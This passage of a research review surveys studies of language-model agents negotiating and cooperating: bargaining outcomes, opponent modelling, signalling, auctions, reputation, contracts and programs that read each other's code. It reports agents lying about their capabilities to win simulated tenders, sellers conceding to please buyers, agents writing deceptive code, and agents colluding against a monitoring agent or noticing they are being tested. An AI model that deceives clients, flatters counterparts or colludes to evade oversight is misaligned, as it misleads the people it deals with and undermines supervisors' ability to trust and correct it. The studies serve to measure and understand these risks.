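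Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's selling as price discrimination, in which the seller discovers each buyer's willingness to pay through a series of offers. The model took 88% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68% when selling to another copy of itself. However, a seller could get different prices from different buyers without inferring anything about them. On average, o3 opened at about three times its floor and gave up 55% of its remaining margin in each round. With a floor of $100, a seller that followed these averages with every buyer would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. It would get $192 from a buyer who accepted the second offer and $141 from one who waited for the third. The tournament measured outcomes and bargaining behaviour, but not what any model believed about its opponent's reservation price.

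Pressure from o3 also made some opponents accept bad deals. When no worthwhile deal existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own floor 11.5% of the time. A buyer who infers a language model's floor from the offers it refuses or accepts therefore has to allow for such mistakes.

### When agents know the other side's priorities

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) measured what negotiating agents inferred about their opponents. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery. Each side had its own private weights for these terms. In some conditions, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked summary of what the other cared about. They ran 100 negotiations per condition and used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs about its opponent from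 the agent's written reasoning.

The agents formed fairly accurate beliefs. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, though this is weak evidence of inference because the answers were in their prompt. Uninformed agents had only the conversation to infer from, but still did better than chance.

Agents did not reliably benefit from knowing the other side's priorities. In the table, 0 is the agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

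| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained. The seller's loss was small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign of the advantage a competent negotiator would get from such information. This seems to be because sellers used it to please the buyer, moving towards what they believed the buyer wanted without asking for anything comparable in return. When the two sides preferred different options on terms such as the warranty or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

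Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This did not bring the deals closer to the best available ones, and the share of failed talks between informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting an opponent and responding well, but in bargaining a good response requires planning exchanges over several turns instead of choosing a single move.

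These agents' preferences would also be hard for a Bayesian opponent model to infer. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The agents often made concessions without gaining on their own top priorities, and sometimes lost ground on them. An observer who assumed that they conceded least on what they valued most would misjudge how much each issue mattered to them.

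*LLM Rationalis?* found a similar lack of adjustment in four other models. People adapted to the situation and inferred the opponent's position, whereas the models tended to open at the extremes of the possible range regardless of their bargaining power. This comparison is based mainly on the pattern of offers, so it is indirect evidence about what the models inferred.

### Contests

The largest contest so far took place at MIT. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that then met in over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. This does not necessarily contradict the Yale result that accommodating buyers did badly, because an agent can speak warmly while conceding slowly. Some of the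 contest's scenarios also involved several issues, and in these a friendly agent may learn more about what the other side wants. The reported results cover deals and their value, so they cannot confirm that explanation.

*PieArena* (2026) compared more than 25,000 negotiations between agents with 167 human sessions at a business school and concluded that the best agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. It, too, scored the agents on outcomes.

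An agent's results also depend on its opponent. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 38% of the surplus as a buyer against itself, but 55% against Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Gemini split the surplus almost equally against itself and took 67% as a buyer against the other two. The study measured outcomes, such as the deal rate and the split of the surplus, which are not enough to tell whether Gemini adapted to its opponents or had a style that worked against them.

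Training can improve negotiation outcomes without a separate model of the opponent. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against an extremely stubborn seller. GPT-5.4 reached a deal in under 7% of cases, while a much smaller model trained on negotiation results did so in 40%. The trained model may have recognised the seller's stubbornness or merely learned to keep trying, and the study's measures, deals and prices, cannot distinguish the two.

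### Agent marketplaces

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were getting worse deals. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a similar effect in simulated retail sales, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. One agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone paid $900. Neither report covers what the agents inferred about each other.

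*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business and bargain with suppliers. None got prices down to a supplier's cost. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range on average and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. The suppliers followed six patterns of behaviour, but results depended much less on the supplier's pattern than on which model was bargaining. These results again measure outcomes, and the models were not asked to identify a supplier's pattern or estimate its costs.

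Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents inferred the preferences of their own users, rather than those of their counterparts. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and agents then traded the books for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their users, and less because of how they traded. Even an agent that perfectly inferred its counterpart's goals would therefore have learned a rather inaccurate version of what that counterpart's user wanted.

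### Lying to win a tender

In a tender, sellers compete for one client, who has to work out what each can really do. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents lied about their capabilities to win a simulated contract. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported on it for Reuters in September, in *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders had private profiles listing their true abilities, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based only on their public statements. A separate GPT-4o auditor could see the profiles and marked false claims.

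After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened, rewrote its own instructions and tried again. The table shows the results, before and after this revision, when the instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim | Tenders won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% | 4% → 20% |
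| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% | 6% → 48% |

Reuters reported that deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the three Chinese models, measured as a share of turns. The share of sessions with deception rose by only 4 to 8 points because nearly every session already contained a false claim.

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception because deception wins. The agents lied more and won more with revised instructions, but they had already lied in most sessions when they were winning almost nothing, so something else in the revised instructions may have mattered more. When the researchers told agents to revise towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every tender, but the auditor counted more false claims per session from this version than from the one revised without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret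 the higher count as extra rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a truthful bidder would have done.

The researchers also asked the agents whether they had been deceptive. After revising without guidance, the agents admitted every case the auditor had found, which suggests that they were not simply confused about their abilities. The study did not measure what the agents thought the client would believe, or how much the client believed each claim. The client could not inspect anyone's past work or penalise a winner who failed to deliver, so bidders risked nothing by exaggerating.

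## Making statements credible

The client in Ying and colleagues' tender could try to get better at spotting false claims. It could also change the terms, for instance by paying only on delivery, so that a bidder who cannot do the work gains little by winning. Such changes give agents a reason to say what they really want or plan, so others have less to infer.

### Costly signals

A claim is credible if the speaker backs it with an action that would be worthwhile only if the claim were true. Suppose the car seller says he is in no hurry. A buyer who believes him will pay $6,800, and one who doesn't will pay $6,200. Any seller would say this, but the seller can back up his claim by turning down the lower offer and waiting a week. If waiting costs a patient seller $100 and a hurried one $700, only the patient seller will wait for the extra $600. If it cost both of them $100, both would wait,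 and the buyer would learn nothing.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as its example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker won't bother with education if 2 − y is less than 1, so y must be above 1.
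- A more productive worker will get it if 2 − y/2 is more than 1, so y must be below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive.

This can leave everyone worse off. If the groups are the same size and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With a requirement of 1.2 units of education, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 but have 1.4 left after paying 0.6 for their education.

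A signal also stops working when sending it takes everyone little effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring an application to the job took effort, and an application one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Once language models were in wide use, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulation of the older market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

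*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also concludes that AI writing made cover letters less informative, but finds no evidence that it affected overall matching rates or wages. An employer who picks a worse applicant still fills the job, so the finding on matching rates is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's main result. However, their simulation also predicted a 5% fall in wages.

### Truthful mechanisms

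Whoever writes the rules can sometimes make honesty the best strategy. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $90 to one bidder. The table shows what she gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | She bids $80 | She bids $90 | She bids $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
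| $85 | 0 (she loses the auction) | $5 | $5 |
| $95 | 0 | 0 | −$5 |

Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding below $90 can only make her miss a purchase worth making, and bidding above it can only make her overpay. This is true whatever the others bid, so she doesn't need to predict their bids.

Economists have a general result about such rules, called the revelation principle. Suppose that under some set of rules, each type of participant has settled on a best strategy. A trusted program could instead ask participants for their types and play those strategies for them. Nobody would gain by lying, because the program would then play the wrong strategy for them. A designer therefore needs to consider only rules under which people report their private information truthfully, as the Nobel Prize website explains in *Mechanism design theory*. If no such rules can achieve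 a result, no other rules can either. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining with private reservation prices therefore holds for any bargaining rules.

A truthful mechanism requires participants to trust whoever runs it. In a second-price auction, a seller who sees the sealed bids can invent a rival bid just below the highest one. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) cites a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to taking advantage of high mail bids from a trusting elderly customer. Bidders who expect this should treat the auction as one where the winner pays their own bid, and bid less than the item is worth to them.

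Participants also have to recognise that honesty is best. People often don't in sealed-bid auctions, according to *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), but they do better when the price rises on a clock and each bidder only has to decide when to drop out. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two small language models bid in an auction where truthful bidding was the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of $90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids from $75 to $100. The right bidder won every time, but an observer who took the second model's bids as its true values would usually have been wrong.

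### Repetition and reputation

Without an organiser to set the rules, a promise can still be credible if an agent loses more later by breaking it than it gains now. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects forever. This strategy is called grim trigger, and Alon and colleagues gave it to their receiver. Let δ (delta) be the weight an agent gives to each round relative to the one before. It is lower if the agent is impatient or the game might end.

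- Keeping a promise to cooperate is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).
- Breaking it now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ must be at least 0.5. With δ = 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9. With δ = 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it is worth about 5.4.

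Above this threshold, "I will cooperate" is self-committing, because a speaker who expects the partner to believe the statement has a reason to cooperate. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each player expects the other always to defect, neither can do better by cooperating.

The players also must not know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round because they have no later cooperation to lose. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

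Punishment works only on an agent that others can recognise. If a betrayer can come back under a new name and everyone trusts newcomers, it can earn 5 in every round, minus the price of each new identity. For honesty to earn at least as much, a new identity has to cost at least 2/δ, or 2.5 if δ is 0.8. An entry fee of this size is a costly signal, since an honest agent pays it once and a serial betrayer pays it every round. The fee may also keep out honest agents that expect to play only a few rounds.

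Errors of observation are a problem too. If each player misreads the other's move one time in ten, the chance that neither makes a mistake is 81% in a single round but only 35% over five rounds. Under a grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving policy survives mistakes better but punishes betrayal less.

A reputation system lets strangers punish betrayals they did not suffer themselves, but they have to interpret the record. If an agent refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, a stranger who sees only the refusal will treat it as a betrayal and punish the wrong agent. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites Ohtsuki and Iwasa's exhaustive search of simple rules for judging others and acting on those judgements. Only eight combinations of judging and acting rules were stable and sustained cooperation when players sometimes acted or observed wrongly.

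### Binding agreements

If someone can enforce a promise, the listener doesn't have to judge whether the speaker means it. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes how the Diplomacy league of the 2017 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition enforced deals. Participants wrote only the negotiating part of their agents. The same tactical program chose every agent's moves and always carried out the agreed deals, so no agent could break one. By contrast, nothing enforced the announcements in Shi and colleagues' repeated games, and the agents often broke them.

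Enforcement covers only what the agreement specifies. In the Diplomacy league, players could agree on specific orders for a given season, or promise to keep out of certain provinces. An agent could honour such a deal and still attack somewhere it did not mention. Outside a game, an enforcer must also be able to observe whether each side kept its word, which is easier for a payment than for a promise to do one's best.

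A contract can change the payoffs of actions instead of dictating which actions to take. For example, both players in the prisoner's dilemma could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must hand over 3 points.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player's promise to cooperate is believable. This requires something that both players value and can transfer.

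Players can also hand their decisions to a mediator, a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then earns 3 by delegating too, but only 1 by keeping the decision and defecting. Delegating is also safe, because the mediator never cooperates with a player who might defect.

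### Simulating the other player

Unlike a person, an AI agent can be copied, so its developer can give others a copy to test. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to find out what the other will do.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering using an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit equally. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice therefore refuses, and neither gains anything. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in isolation and see what it will do.

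Alice can't simply test it every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be tempted to save the $7,000. But if she never tested, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where she uses the test, both sides randomise:

- Bobble defects 7% of the time. If Alice trusts blindly, she earns 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average. If she tests and walks away from a defector, she earns 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is the same.
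- Alice tests five times out of six. Defecting succeeds only when she doesn't, so it earns Bobble $150,000 / 6 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

Both do better than with no deal, although the equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player being simulated, simulation that uses few enough resources makes possible an equilibrium that benefits both players. Some games with tied payoffs are exceptions.

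In other games, simulation can hurt one player or both. In a zero-sum game, only the player running the simulation can benefit. In another example, two people consider starting a business in which one of them would choose a password to protect the profits. If the other could easily simulate that choice, they could steal the money, so the business never starts.

The test also fails if Bobble supplies different code from the code it will run, or if the assistant can tell that it is being tested. Randomness is a third problem, because the 2023 analysis assumes that Alice learns the exact action. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a program whose random choices she cannot predict, so she learns only the odds. Bobble could then have its assistant cooperate just over 80% of the time. If Alice had already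 paid for the test, she would still trust the assistant, because her expected gain would be slightly above zero. But this gain would not cover the $7,000 cost of the test, so she would not pay for it in the first place, and the deal would collapse again.

The 2024 paper also identifies a remedy, letting Alice trust the program partially. In its version of the game, full trust earns her $20,000 if the program cooperates and costs her $100,000 if it defects, while partial trust earns $10,000 or costs $25,000. To stop her from switching to partial trust, the program has to cooperate about 88% of the time. Full trust then earns her nearly $6,000 on average, enough to pay for a $2,000 test.

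### Programs that read each other

In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 each. If one player switched to a program that always defects, the other player's CliqueBot would defect too, and both would get 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that differs from it only by a comment in the code.

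Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a more flexible program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so the condition holds and the proof exists.

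*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls a similar result for a program named FairBot a proof of concept, which seems right. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models have made this more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

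But readable code can still mislead. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, the ones told to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead its reader. In a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma where more successful types of agent became more common, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable.

Greater transparency may also help agents cooperate against the people supervising them. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to represent collusion, for example between an AI agent and a second agent meant to report its misconduct. When they gave programs more information about each other, the programs could sustain more cooperation. A designer who wants agents to monitor each other may therefore want to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

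### Comparing the mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several of these mechanisms using the same language models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, tried every combination of models three times, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

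Each round of the repeated games had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents could see the last three rounds. In the games with contracts or mediators, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, all the agents voted, and the winning proposal applied to any agent that accepted it. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others.

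| Mechanism | Average payoff, equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, showing their past games | 0.32 | not measured |
| New partners, also showing the past games of those they had played | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational players in these games, so the differences between them must come largely from how the models behaved. Contracts and mediators need only one agent to propose good terms and the rest to accept them, after which the best choice is usually obvious.

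Cooperation fell by about half when partners changed every round, although agents could see what their new partners had done before. The models used this information badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit. They also defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Showing them more history made the results worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under the reputation systems tended to rise when the chance of another round was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts.

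The near-perfect results in the last column come from populations in which weaker models, especially GPT-4o, had become rare, so they do not show that individual models learned to cooperate. In the equal mix, contracts divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if all players had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

The benchmark enforced every contract automatically and at no cost, which gives contracts an advantage over repeated play, where agents must punish each other themselves. Shi and colleagues also point out that it measures cooperation but not whether agents do what they said they would.
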